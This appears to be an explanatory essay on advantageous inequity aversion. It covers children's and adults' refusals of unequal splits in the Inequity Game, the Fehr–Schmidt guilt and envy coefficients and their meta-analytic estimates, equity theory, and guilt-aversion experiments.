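# Aversion to unearned advantage: whether guilt at having more restrains people when no one is watching

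## What it means to refuse an advantage, and how it is measured

Advantageous inequity aversion is the willingness to give up something to avoid having more than another person. For example, an experimenter lays out four sweets for a child and one for a stranger sitting opposite her, and the child pulls a handle that tips all five away rather than accept the split. Many psychologists call the feeling behind such a refusal guilt. Disadvantageous inequity aversion is the willingness to give up something to avoid having less than another person, as when the same child turns down one sweet because the stranger would get four. Economists study both with games played for real money, and developmental psychologists with games played for sweets.

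Blake and McAuliffe (2011), in *I had so much it didn't seem fair*, ran the experiment with the sweets in public parks in and around Boston. They paired children aged four to eight who did not know each other and sat them face to face at a machine with two trays. One child, the decider, worked the handles. The green handle dropped each child's sweets into that child's bowl, and the red one dropped everything into a covered bowl in the middle. The other child could do nothing. In the advantageous condition, the decider faced six offers of 4–1 (four for the decider, one for the other child) and six of 1–1. Children sometimes refuse for other reasons, such as disliking a colour of Skittle, so aversion is measured as refusing the unequal offers more often than the equal ones. Ten of the thirteen eight-year-olds did that, while younger children mostly took the sweets. Thirteen is a small group,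 but several of them refused all six unequal offers and so gave up 24 sweets each. One eight-year-old explained, "Sometimes I had more and I wanted it to be fair."

### Why refusing is not generosity

The stranger loses a sweet when the decider refuses a 4–1 split, so the refusal is not kind. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) models altruism toward another person as one's own payoff plus a weight, a, times the other person's payoff. Accepting 4–1 is then worth 4 + a and refusing is worth 0, so a generous child accepts, and the more generous she is, the stronger her reason to accept. A child who wants the largest total also accepts, since accepting yields five sweets and refusing yields none. So does a child who cares only about whoever has least, because the stranger gets one sweet instead of none.

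Spite doesn't explain the refusals either. The weight would have to fall below −4 to make refusing worthwhile, and a child that spiteful would also refuse the 1–1 offers, which the children in the parks rarely did. The remaining explanation is that they object to the gap itself, or to being the one who gets more.

### What each game can show

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another, who has no say. A player who gives away three coins out of ten narrows the gap, but she also helps someone and raises the lower payoff without reducing the total. Her gift could therefore come from any of the motives that refusing 4–1 rules out. Blake and McAuliffe point out a similar problem with tasks in which a child chooses between 1–1 and 2–0. She may choose 1–1 because she thinks everyone should get something. A child who objected to the gap would also choose 1–1 over 2–1,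 where both options give everyone something, but the earlier experiments had not offered that choice.

In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People often refuse small shares, perhaps to punish a stingy proposer, and occasionally refuse large ones. Blake and McAuliffe describe an experiment with nine-year-olds at a summer camp, 23 per cent of whom turned down eight points for themselves when the proposer would have kept two. Their motive is hard to determine, because the rules gave proposers only two options and some children may have been unwilling to profit from a playmate's bad luck.

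The machine in the parks was the first version of the Inequity Game, in which one of two players accepts or rejects a split set by the experimenter, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Since the other player did not propose the split, the decider has nobody to punish for it. *The Developmental Foundations of Human Fairness*, a review of this research by McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, reports that children refuse the larger share when another child would receive the smaller one but keep it when they play without a partner, so a dislike of large amounts cannot explain the refusals.

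In *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality*, McAuliffe, Benjamin and Warneken (2022) used the machine to test 104 pairs of adults in a public plaza in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Deciders refused splits that gave them the larger share more often than they refused equal splits, whether they played for sweets or for tokens worth ten cents each, though adults refused less often overall than children had in earlier work. The adults gave up little by refusing, since a 4–1 split in tokens was worth forty cents to the decider, and 18 of the 62 participants who played for sweets took none home.

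Acceptances can also be misleading. Some of the adults shared their winnings after the game, and a decider who plans to share can take the four and even things up later. Blake and McAuliffe also timed the handle pulls. Eight-year-olds took longer over 4–1 offers than over 1–1 offers, and they were no quicker when they accepted the 4–1 offers than when they refused them, so a child may be uneasy about an advantage and still take it.

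### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, put both aversions into one formula. For two people it runs:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Uᵢ is person i's satisfaction (economists say utility), xᵢ is what i receives, and xⱼ is what the other person, j, receives. max(…, 0) is the difference in the brackets or zero, whichever is larger, so at most one of the two penalties applies. The envy coefficient, αᵢ, is how much satisfaction i loses for each unit i is behind, and the guilt coefficient, βᵢ, is how much i loses for each unit i is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody's β is larger than their α, because people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β is at least zero and less than 1. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but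 left them out because they hardly affect the outcomes of the games in the paper.

A person with a guilt coefficient (β) of 0.6 has ten dollars to divide with a stranger. If she keeps eight, she is six dollars ahead, and the split is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 to her. An even split is worth 5, so she prefers to share equally. If her coefficient were 0.4, the 8–2 split would be worth 5.6 and she would prefer it to an even one. The threshold is 0.5 because each dollar she gives up while ahead narrows the gap by two, so giving makes her better off only if 2β is greater than 1.

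For a group of n people the formula averages the comparisons:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sign Σⱼ means the sum over everyone except i, and dividing by n − 1 keeps the weight of the comparisons from growing with the size of the group. Person i compares herself with each of the others and does not care about gaps among them. If she is far ahead of everyone else and gives one of them a dollar, her average lead shrinks by n/(n − 1) dollars, so she gives only if her guilt coefficient is above (n − 1)/n. This threshold is 0.5 with one other person and 0.9 with nine others, so someone in a large group may dislike being ahead quite strongly and still find no single gift worth making.

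Refusing an advantage costs more than giving some of it away. Accepting a 4–1 split in one's own favor is worth 4 − 3β, where β is the guilt coefficient, and refusing is worth zero, so only a person with β above 4/3 would refuse. The formula keeps β below 1, because at β = 1 people would throw away a dollar just to be a dollar less ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt found "very implausible". They conclude that in the ultimatum game a responder accepts any offer of half or more.

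Yet most of the eight-year-olds in the parks refused at least some of the 4–1 offers. A child with a bowl full of Skittles may not value the next four very much, in which case refusing them was a smaller sacrifice than the number of sweets suggests. Or she may be following a rule or performing for her parents, rather than weighing the size of the gap against the sweets she would give up.

### The uneasy overpaid

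The idea that having more can be unpleasant is older than the formula. In *Toward an Understanding of Inequity* (1963), J. Stacy Adams, a psychologist at General Electric, argued that overpaid workers feel uneasy, as underpaid workers do. His account, which became known as equity theory, holds that workers compare what they get out of a job (pay, status, perks) with what they put in (effort, training, seniority), and then compare that balance with someone else's. In a later chapter, Adams defined equity as having the same ratio of outcomes to inputs as the other person. When the ratios differ in either direction, the result is tension, "be it anger or guilt".

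This standard differs from plain equality because it takes into account what each person puts in. A subordinate does not usually resent a supervisor's higher pay if the supervisor has more experience and responsibility. Players in the laboratory have put in nothing, and their roles are assigned by chance, so Fehr and Schmidt treat the equal split as fair. Any lead in such a game is an unearned advantage, meaning that the player has more because of luck, assignment or power rather than work or agreement.

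Adams expected people to tolerate more overpayment than underpayment, because they can put a modest excess down to "good fortune". He admitted that there was no direct, reliable evidence for this. The closest evidence came from Elliott Jaques's work on British workers. Those paid ten per cent less than they thought fair felt actively aggrieved, while those paid ten to fifteen per cent more felt they were getting preferential treatment, with some underlying unease.

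People can feel this kind of unease without taking less. Adams listed the ways they can get rid of it, and most of them let the person keep the money. An overpaid worker can work harder, decide that his qualifications justify the salary, or start comparing himself with someone better paid. If he is poorly qualified, he might even try to have a better-qualified colleague transferred. Adams did include taking a pay cut, but thought it improbable. So guilt at having more limits what a person takes only if the person feels it and relieves it by taking less.

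### Goods, rank and who applies the brake

Adams counted job status, like pay, among the outcomes of work. The two often go together, but they are different advantages, as a study of supermarket checkouts that Adams retells shows. At each counter a "ringer" worked the till and a lower-paid "bundler" packed the bags, and the staff regarded the bundler as working for the ringer. Rush hours produced mismatched pairs, such as a male college student of 21 packing for a schoolgirl of 17. Both ringers and bundlers told the investigator that such pairings were unfair, but it was the bundlers who corrected the imbalance, by packing more slowly. A store with many mismatched pairs needed about 27 per cent more labour for the same sales than a store with few.

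Experiments like the Inequity Game measure unease about having more goods than someone else. A decider who refuses a 4–1 split in her favour gives up her lead in sweets but keeps all of her control, since the other child loses a sweet and has no say. Whether people feel anything similar about dominance, meaning rank or control over others held by force, threat or command of resources, needs separate evidence.

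The source of the restraint also matters. An internal brake is a motive that limits what an agent takes even when no one can see, punish or reward it. An external brake comes from other people, through a veto, a penalty or their good opinion. The ultimatum game mixes the two. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a proposer with a guilt coefficient above one half offers an even split without needing the threat of a veto. A proposer below one half offers only the smallest share the responder will accept, α/(1 + 2α), where α is the responder's envy coefficient. That share is 30 per cent when α is 0.75, and it approaches half as α grows. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and an offer in that range could come from a proposer who feels guilt or from one who expects the responder to refuse less. Experimenters can separate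 these motives by removing the responder's veto, which turns the ultimatum game into a dictator game. McAuliffe and colleagues report that children of about six to eight already offer more when the other player can refuse.

The Inequity Game gives the other child no veto, but in the Boston parks that child sat across the table and the parents looked on. Blake and McAuliffe call a concern for reputation "one strong possibility" for why children refused, and allow that those children might have accepted if nobody had been watching. If discomfort at having more disappears when nobody is looking, it offers no protection against a person who has escaped other people's notice or grown too powerful for them to punish.

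There are four accounts of why people refuse an advantage. Fehr and Schmidt's is that people dislike being ahead, so the gap bothers them whether or not anyone is watching. A rival account is that people feel guilty toward a particular person whom the advantage would hurt or let down. After the Boston experiment, Peter Blake concluded that refusing an advantage "seems to be learned" and traced it to the societies in which children grow up. The most sceptical account is that people refuse an advantage to look fair, either to others (a reputational motive) or to themselves (a self-image motive).

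## The view that people dislike being ahead

Economists have a simple account in which people turn down or give away an advantage because they dislike unequal outcomes in themselves, whether they have more or less than others. Having more than someone else reduces the pleasure of having it, so a person will pay to narrow the gap if the price is low enough. The account doesn't require her to feel sorry for the other person, think she has broken a rule or care whether anyone is watching.

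Fehr and Schmidt proposed this dislike of gaps to explain why two people who bargain over a sum usually share it fairly evenly, while people in laboratory markets settle for extremely lopsided results. They argued that most groups contain both selfish and fair-minded people, and that the rules of the game determine which of them set the outcome. If several proposers compete for a single responder, who can accept one offer or refuse them all, they outbid each other until she is getting almost everything. If she takes the whole of a sum of 1, she is 1 ahead of each proposer, and the result is worth 1 − β to her, where β is her guilt coefficient. Refusing is worth zero, so anyone with a β below 1 accepts. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2023) report that responders in such experiments do take nearly the whole sum. A responder can therefore dislike being ahead and still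 accept, because her only alternative is to leave everyone with nothing.

Much of Fehr and Schmidt's evidence concerns having less. Clark and Oswald calculated what each of roughly 10,000 British people could expect to earn given their circumstances. At the same actual pay, people with higher expected earnings were less satisfied with their jobs. For the dislike of having more, Fehr and Schmidt relied on a 1989 experiment by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman. Participants ranked outcomes that differed in how much they and another person received, and the researchers used the rankings to work out how the other person's payoff affected their satisfaction. Participants strongly disliked getting less than the other person. Many also disliked getting more, though the effect was weaker. But ranking an outcome lower requires little sacrifice and doesn't show that anyone would give up money to avoid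 it.

In a 2007 experiment by Dawes and colleagues, players received incomes at random, so any advantage was unearned. They could then spend their own money to change other players' incomes. According to McAuliffe and colleagues, they paid to lower the incomes of players who had received more than others and to raise the incomes of players who had received less. McAuliffe and colleagues count the payments that raised incomes as advantageous inequity aversion, but players might have made them only to help poorer strangers.

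### How strong the dislike is

Fehr and Schmidt chose guilt coefficients to match what people had done in earlier ultimatum games, rather than measuring them in individuals. They assigned a coefficient of zero to 30 per cent of people, 0.25 to another 30 per cent and 0.6 to the remaining 40 per cent. In their model, only people with a coefficient above 0.5 give anything in a two-person dictator game, and they give half. The assumed values therefore imply an average gift of 20 per cent of the money, about the average that Fehr and Charness report for real dictators.

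The formula predicts individual gifts less well. It implies that a dictator keeps everything or shares equally, but many real dictators give something in between. A penalty that grew faster than the gap would produce such gifts, because a large lead would then be more uncomfortable per dollar than a small one. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that some dictators seem to have preferences like this. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest later estimated a version of the formula in which both penalties could grow faster or slower than the gap. They found that one penalty was nearly proportional to the gap and the other grew more slowly, and neither pattern would lead a dictator to give an amount in between.

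Many researchers have since estimated the coefficients from people's choices, and Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) pooled the results in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, dated December 2022. Their search returned 1,916 articles, of which 40 contained usable estimates, 145 of envy and 144 of guilt. They gave more weight to the more precise estimates and adjusted for some articles contributing several. The mean envy coefficient was 0.467 and the mean guilt coefficient 0.331, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean for guilt lies between 0.266 and 0.396. The average for guilt has changed little as the data have grown. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, the July 2022 version, reported 0.426 for envy and 0.290 for guilt, from 85 estimates in 26 articles. Fehr and Charness (2024), in a later manuscript of their review, cite a further round with 297 estimates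 from 41 articles, which put envy at 0.533 and guilt at 0.326.

The estimates vary widely around the averages. In the December version, 21 of the 144 guilt estimates were zero or negative, which would mean that the people in those experiments were indifferent to being ahead or enjoyed it. In the 140 cases where researchers estimated both coefficients, envy was larger than guilt in only 57, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that being behind always hurts at least as much as being ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi also found more guilt among participants from southern Europe than among those from northern Europe and the United States.

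Nunnari and Pozzi concluded that there was no compelling evidence of researchers selectively reporting their estimates. They did find a jump in the number of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, which can be a sign that researchers tried several analyses and kept the best. But their other tests suggested that this had not happened, and the mean guilt coefficient rose to 0.400 when they corrected for possible bias.

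The kind of game matters more for restraint. Fehr and Charness report a mean guilt coefficient of 0.387 in dictator games. In strategic games, where each player's result depends on what the other does, it falls to 0.214, while the mean envy coefficient rises from 0.266 to 0.727. They suggest that players in strategic games are more likely to see each other as opponents. If so, discomfort at being ahead is weakest among rivals, who have the most reason to try to get ahead.

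### What each act would take

Whether a coefficient of 0.33 or 0.4 restrains anyone depends on what restraint costs. Suppose a person who is ahead gives up one unit, and the other person's payoff changes by k. The gap shrinks by 1 + k, so she is better off for it only if β(1 + k) is greater than 1, or

β > 1 / (1 + k).

This gives thresholds of 0.5 for handing over a dollar, where k is 1, and 4/3 for refusing a 4–1 split, where k is −1/4. When she throws away a sweet that nobody else would have got, k is 0 and she needs a β above 1. A smaller β can explain giving when the recipient gains more than the giver loses. In a game that Mariana Blanco and two other economists ran in 2005, each player could put pounds into a shared pot that paid 70p to both players for every pound. Contributing a pound cost a player 30p and gave her partner 70p, so a player who was ahead needed a β of only 0.3 to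 contribute.

| Act by a person who is ahead | She gives up | The other person | Guilt coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put £1 into a pot that pays each player 70p | 30p | gains 70p | above 0.3 |
| Hand over $1 in a dictator game | $1 | gains $1 | above 0.5 |
| Throw away an extra sweet | 1 sweet | gets the same either way | above 1 |
| Refuse a 4–1 split, leaving both with nothing | 4 sweets | loses 1 sweet | above 4/3 |

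The mean estimates of β are high enough for the first act and too low for the others. The cap of 1 also rules out refusing any other split in her favour. If the split gives her a and the other person b, with a larger than b, she refuses only if β is above a/(a − b). That fraction is 1 when the other person gets nothing and larger otherwise. To refuse a 3–2 split, she would need a β above 3, because she would be giving up three sweets to close a gap of one. Psychologists often cite the 1999 paper when they discuss people who reject an advantage, although its assumptions imply that no one would do so.

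Raising the cap on β would let the formula account for the refusals, but it would also predict implausible behavior. When a person is ahead, the formula equals (1 − β) times her own payoff plus β times the other person's. With a β of 4/3, the weight on her own payoff is −1/3. A child who had more sweets than another child would then be worse off with each extra sweet, and a person who found a ten-dollar note in the street would throw it away if her companion had found nothing.

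The formula also poorly fits the adults whom McAuliffe and colleagues tested in a public plaza. Of the 104 pairs, 50 faced splits that favoured the decider and 54 faced splits that favoured the other player. A decider who refuses a 1–4 split gives up one sweet and closes a gap of three, so she needs an envy coefficient of only a little over 1/3 to refuse. The average envy in the meta-analysis is above that threshold, while the average guilt is far below the 4/3 needed to refuse a 4–1 split. Adults should therefore have refused 1–4 splits and accepted 4–1 splits. But when they played for sweets, they refused 4–1 splits more often than equal ones and were no more likely to refuse 1–4 splits than equal ones. An earlier experiment with sweets by the same group produced a similar pattern.

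Adults playing for tokens refused both kinds of unequal split more often than equal ones. McAuliffe and colleagues write in their abstract that adults rejected advantageous splits of sweets but not of money. Their detailed results contradict this, because the refusals of advantageous splits were statistically significant for both rewards and the estimated effect was the same size. The reward did matter when the split was disadvantageous, as adults objected to having less money but not to having fewer sweets. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that accepting a 1–4 split of sweets let adults do something nice for a stranger while giving up little. Refusals were infrequent overall, and only 42 pairs played for tokens, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between money and sweets in the advantageous condition.

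### Taking from many people

So far the person who is ahead has faced one other person. Someone with power over a group could take a little from everybody, and the n-person version of the formula gives the coefficient that would stop her. Suppose she is already ahead of each of the other n − 1 people and takes one unit from each. Her payoff rises by n − 1. Each of them loses one unit, so her lead over each grows by n, and her average lead also grows by n. Her satisfaction changes by

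(n − 1) − βn,

and she refrains only if β is above (n − 1)/n, the same threshold as for giving a dollar to one of them. It rises from 0.5 in a group of two to 0.83 in a group of six, 0.99 in a group of a hundred and 0.999 in a group of a thousand. The restraint weakens as the group grows.

This result is calculated from the formula, and no experiment supports it. It follows from averaging her lead over the other people. With one other person, each dollar she takes widens her lead by two dollars. In a crowd, each victim's loss is only a small part of the average, so the average lead grows mostly because of her own gain. The formula therefore implies that taking a dollar from one person in a group of a thousand bothers her hardly more than finding a dollar in the street.

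The formula gives the opposite result if it adds up the gaps without dividing by n − 1. She would then refrain whenever β was above 1/n, so a large population would be better protected than a single person. Dividing by n − 1 makes it easier to compare games of different sizes, but it is not a finding about how people feel when they have more than many others. The undivided sum might better describe someone who pictured each of her victims separately.

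### Differences between people

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, measured the guilt coefficient (β) for each person. Individual measurements can show whether most people have some restraint or a few have a great deal, which an average can't. They gave 72 students at Royal Holloway, none of them economists, a list of 21 choices. One option was always £20 for the student and nothing for a stranger. The other was an equal split, which rose in £1 steps from nothing each to £20 each. The coefficient is calculated from the point at which a student switched to the equal split. A student who is indifferent between £20–£0 and £12 each, for example, has a β of 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. Eleven of the 72 made choices that did not fit a single value for each coefficient, so Blanco and colleagues analysed the other 61.

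The students varied widely. Six preferred £20–£0 to £20 each, though equality would have cost them nothing. Two preferred that both players get nothing, a preference that Fehr and Schmidt had thought implausible, although each choice had only one chance in 168 of determining a student's pay, so those two were not giving up £20 for certain. Overall, 56 per cent of the students had a β of 0.5 or more, compared with the 40 per cent that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. If the formula is right about groups, then with these coefficients more than half of the students would refuse to take a pound from one other person, seven of the 61 would refuse to take a pound from each of five others, and only the two who preferred nothing for both would refuse to take a pound from each of 999 others.

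The students also played an ultimatum game, in which they said in advance which offers they would refuse. Seven said they would refuse any offer above a certain level, itself more than half of the money, which requires a β above 1. Blanco and colleagues point out that these students could be almost sure nobody would make such an offer. More students were willing to refuse an advantage when refusing was very unlikely to lose them money.

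A motive that restrains people should show up in more than one situation. Blanco and colleagues tested this by using each student's coefficient, β, to predict what the same student would do in other games. A student with a β above 0.5 should offer half in the ultimatum game, whatever she expects the responder to refuse. Of the 33 such students, 18 (55 per cent) did, compared with 11 of the 26 students with a lower β (42 per cent), a difference small enough to be due to chance. A student with a β below 0.3 should put nothing into the shared pot, but 13 of the 20 such students contributed.

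The predictions for the group as a whole were much better. With 33 students above 0.5, the formula predicted at least 33 equal offers, and there were 29. With 20 students below 0.3, it predicted that at least 20 people would contribute nothing to the pot, and 17 did. These were often not the students the formula had picked out, though, so it is little help in predicting which individuals will hold back.

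### The dispute over the coefficients

The mismatch bears on an older dispute about the formula. In 2010 the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticised the methods of experimental economics, using the 1999 paper as a case study, and objected to how Fehr and Schmidt had chosen and used the coefficients. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in a reply published that year. The underlying question is how much a theory explains if its makers can adjust it to fit behaviour they already know about.

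Fehr and Schmidt had inferred the guilt coefficients (β) from ultimatum offers, which a selfish proposer may also make for fear of a refusal. Blanco and colleagues explain that such offers can at best sort people into three broad ranges of β. To fit the results of other experiments, Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that no one's β is above 0.83, which is (n − 1)/n for a group of six, and that people with more envy tend to have more guilt. But seven of the Royal Holloway students had a β above 0.83. Envy and guilt were unrelated among the students (correlation −0.03), and Nunnari and Pozzi found no correlation in the estimates they collected either.

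One defence of the formula is that its two coefficients, fitted to one kind of game, roughly matched behaviour in several others, including markets in which people look selfish. Fehr and Schmidt wrote in 1999 that its straight-line penalties might not be fully realistic, and Fehr has since accepted that the first values for the coefficients were provisional. Fehr and Charness write that the 1999 paper did not include "a systematic attempt to identify the model parameters empirically", and that such an attempt requires many choices by the same person at different prices.

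### How many people dislike being ahead

A test that the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer published in 2015 sorts people into types. They choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one, which sometimes puts them ahead and sometimes behind. Inequality-averse people will pay to raise the other person's payoff when they are ahead and to lower it when they are behind. Altruists never pay to lower it, so people's choices when they have less show whether they object to gaps or are simply generous.

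In the student samples that Fehr and Charness collected, only 7 to 12 per cent of people were inequality-averse, while 28 to 50 per cent were altruists and 29 to 58 per cent were selfish. The inequality-averse share was higher in broad population samples, at 23 per cent in Denmark, 42 per cent in the United States and 65 per cent in Germany, while selfish people made up 5 to 20 per cent. When researchers repeated the test with the German panel two years later, the inequality-averse share was 68 per cent. Newer studies use an algorithm to group people by their choices without fixing the number of types in advance. These studies found inequality-averse, altruistic and mostly selfish groups in both Denmark and Switzerland, and the inequality-averse group was the largest in each sample, at 37 to 51 per cent. In the published version of their review, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude that purely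 selfish people are a minority.

Students may thus be a poor guide to how common the dislike is, and most of the experiments behind the formula used them. But the types show only the direction of people's preferences, not their strength. Someone with a guilt coefficient of 0.1 can count as inequality-averse, yet would still keep the whole sum in an ordinary dictator game.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), who also inferred types from the data, found few people who disliked both being behind and being ahead. In one of their estimates, which Nunnari and Pozzi reproduce, about 41 per cent of people had an envy coefficient of −0.159 and 47 per cent had one of −0.065. A negative envy coefficient means that a person values another's gain even while she is behind. Only 12 per cent, with a coefficient of 0.437, disliked having less. By Kerschbamer's standard, the first two groups are not inequality-averse,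 however they behave when they are ahead.

### Disliking the gap or caring about the other person

An altruist and a person who dislikes inequality can make exactly the same choices while they are ahead. In the rearranged formula, a guilt coefficient of 0.4 means that a person gives a weight of 0.6 to her own payoff and 0.4 to the other person's. Someone who cared that much about the other person but did not mind inequality would choose the same way. Most estimates of the guilt coefficient come from tasks in which giving something up helps whoever has less, so they measure how much people will give up to help the other person and narrow the gap at the same time. Refusing a 4–1 split would distinguish the two motives, but the formula does not allow a guilt coefficient high enough to produce that refusal.

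In 2004, Engelmann and Strobel tried to separate the motives by adding a third person. About 380 economics and business students chose how to divide money among three people, and the chooser's own payoff was the same in every option. Some options gave the group more in total, some gave more to whoever had least, and some reduced overall inequality. According to Fehr and Charness, the students cared about the total and about the worst-off person, but reducing inequality for its own sake played no significant role.

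Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that the selection of students had influenced this result. They found that most economics and business students preferred a larger total to an equal division, while students of other subjects and junior bank employees preferred equality. Many people outside economics departments seem to value an equal division even when it makes the total smaller. But the choosers in Engelmann and Strobel's experiment received the same amount whatever they chose, so their choices show which distributions they favoured but not what they would have given up for them.

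## The view that the feeling is guilt toward a person

People may also turn down an advantage because they would feel partly responsible for wronging a particular person. The guilt coefficient in the Fehr–Schmidt formula leaves out this motive, since it is the same whether the other person feels cheated, expected nothing better or will never find out.

In 1994 the psychologists Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton argued that guilt helps maintain relationships. People feel it mostly toward those they are close to, and it leads them to apologise, make amends and behave better afterwards. Someone who gets more than her share also feels uneasy and gives some of it back, which makes the relationship more equal. Guilt even gives the weaker partner some influence when she cannot force or pay the other, because she can show that she is hurt, but this works only while the stronger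 partner cares about her.

Martin Hoffman, a developmental psychologist, described guilt in people who have done nothing wrong. Survivors of a disaster may feel guilty toward those who died, and well-off people may feel guilty when they compare their lives with those of the poor. Hoffman traced this guilt to empathy. Someone who sees another person suffer shares some of that person's distress, and if she also sees that her own good fortune is undeserved, the distress can turn into self-blame.

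If guilt protects relationships, it should be weak between strangers who will never meet again, such as the players in most laboratory games. Hoffman's explanation can cover strangers, but only when one of them is visibly badly off, which hardly describes a child who gets one sweet instead of four.

### Letting someone down

Economists study a narrower motive called guilt aversion, which means avoiding an act because it would give another person less than one thinks they expect. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested it in 2006, and Pierpaolo Battigalli and Dufwenberg worked out the general theory in 2007. For two people, its simplest form is:

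Uᵢ = xᵢ − γᵢ · max(Eⱼ − xⱼ, 0)

As before, xᵢ and xⱼ are what the two people receive. Eⱼ is what i thinks j expects to receive, and γᵢ is i's sensitivity to guilt. The penalty depends on how far j falls short of Eⱼ, so i can be far ahead of j and feel no guilt if j receives Eⱼ. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also modelled people who mind being blamed for a disappointment, which is closer to a concern for reputation.

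Guilt aversion and inequity aversion can predict different choices, as in a trust game that Nihonsugi, Numano and Haruno (2021) used in *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences*. Player A decides whether to trust player B and states how likely she thinks B is to cooperate. B learns her answer, then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. In one round, cooperating gives A 780 yen and B 650, while defecting gives A 220 and B 910.

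If A puts the chance that B will cooperate at 80 per cent, she expects 0.8 × 780 + 0.2 × 220 = 668 yen, so she falls 448 yen short if he defects. Cooperating costs B 260 yen, so he cooperates if his γ is above 260/448, or 0.58. If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, she expects 556 yen and the shortfall is 336, which raises the threshold to 0.77. A player with a γ of 0.6 would therefore cooperate with the more trusting partner and defect against the less trusting one. Someone who cares only about inequality would treat both partners alike, because defecting puts B 690 yen ahead and cooperating puts him 130 behind whatever A believes. If he doesn't mind being behind, he cooperates whenever his guilt coefficient (β) is above 260/690, or 0.38.

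Testing guilt aversion is difficult because people may assume that others expect whatever they have already decided to do. In the 2006 experiment, players who thought their partners expected more of them cooperated more often, but their plans could have shaped their beliefs. Nihonsugi and colleagues avoided this problem by setting A's stated belief themselves, between 60 and 100 per cent, so that the disappointment varied separately from the gap. They tested 52 people in a brain scanner and 4,723 online, and each person made 45 choices as player B.

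Both motives affected the choices. The estimates imply that players gave a yen of disappointment about 0.43 times the weight of a yen of their own money in the scanner group, and about 0.30 times online. For a yen of inequality, the weights were 0.34 in the scanner group and 0.60 online. In the example, B needs a γ of at least 0.46 for guilt alone to make him cooperate, even if A is certain that he will, so guilt alone would not have persuaded the average player in either group. The two motives also did not explain much of what people did, particularly online, where the model fitted the choices poorly.

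Guilt aversion explains a child's refusal of a 4–1 split even less well than the Fehr–Schmidt formula does. Suppose the other child expects half of the five sweets, or 2.5. If the decider accepts, the other child gets one sweet and is 1.5 short. If she refuses, the other child gets nothing and is 2.5 short. By refusing, the decider gives up four sweets and makes the disappointment worse, so no value of γ would lead her to do it. If children refuse out of guilt, it must be guilt about something other than giving the other child too few sweets.

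### When there is nobody to wrong

A child who plays alone cannot wrong a partner, so she has no reason to refuse an unequal offer out of guilt. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, using the same machine as in the earlier Boston experiment. They offered 103 children aged four to nine four sweets on their own tray and one on the other, with no child sitting opposite. The experimenter explained that sweets on the other side would go back into the bag. The children rarely refused, and they refused 4–1 offers no more often than 1–1 offers. Those who began with the unequal offers refused an average of 1.0 of the six unequal offers and 1.4 of the six equal ones.

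In a separate experiment, 60 pairs of children played the usual version with a partner. The eight- and nine-year-olds refused 4–1 offers more often than equal ones, and more often than children of the same age who played alone did. McAuliffe and colleagues had the experimenter choose half of the offers and used cards drawn from a deck to determine the rest. The children refused both kinds equally often, so they were probably not trying to get the experimenter to divide the sweets differently.

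However, the comparison can't distinguish guilt from a dislike of inequality. Removing the partner removed both the potential victim and the inequality, and the Fehr–Schmidt formula also predicts that a child with no one to compare herself with will take the four sweets. A better test would keep the other person and the inequality, and change only whether the person who is ahead is responsible for it.

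*Advantageous Inequity Aversion Does Not Always Exist* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants seemed to dislike being ahead when they chose the division themselves, but to prefer it when they did not. Guilt explains this difference better than a dislike of inequality does, because the inequality is there in both cases but only people who chose it have anything to feel guilty about. But they are also the only ones others could call greedy, so they may have been protecting their reputation. The researchers suspect that people like being ahead and that something else holds them back when the choice is theirs.

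Guilt toward a person also requires some idea of what that person thinks or feels. Lily Tsoi and Katherine McAuliffe, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describe a study in which six- to nine-year-olds who were better at working out other people's thoughts and feelings more often refused splits in their own favour. To the researchers' surprise, these children also more often refused splits that favoured the other child. Tsoi and McAuliffe suggest that such children think more about the other child's expectation of fairness. Imagining another child's thoughts is just as useful for looking good to that child, so the finding is not evidence of guilt in particular.

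### Feeling bad and taking it anyway

In *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness*, Gerdemann, McAuliffe and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the feeling directly, from how upright children stood after getting more than a peer. They tested 192 children aged four to ten in the Leipzig area. About half played with another child, and the rest played with a container of stickers that nobody would receive. In each round, the child assigned two closed boxes without knowing what was inside, one to each side. In four of the eight rounds, the experimenter secretly turned over the box meant for the peer or the container, so that it yielded one sticker while the child's own box yielded four. Children who played with a peer therefore seemed to have accidentally given the other child less. After each round, the child walked across the room to fetch the next boxes, and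 a depth camera recorded the height of the child's chest compared with earlier walks.

Until the age of about five and a half, children stood taller after getting four stickers to a peer's one than after getting one each. By about eight and a half, they slumped more after the unequal split than after the equal one. Children who played with the container showed no such pattern. The children's answers about how they had felt changed with age in much the same way.

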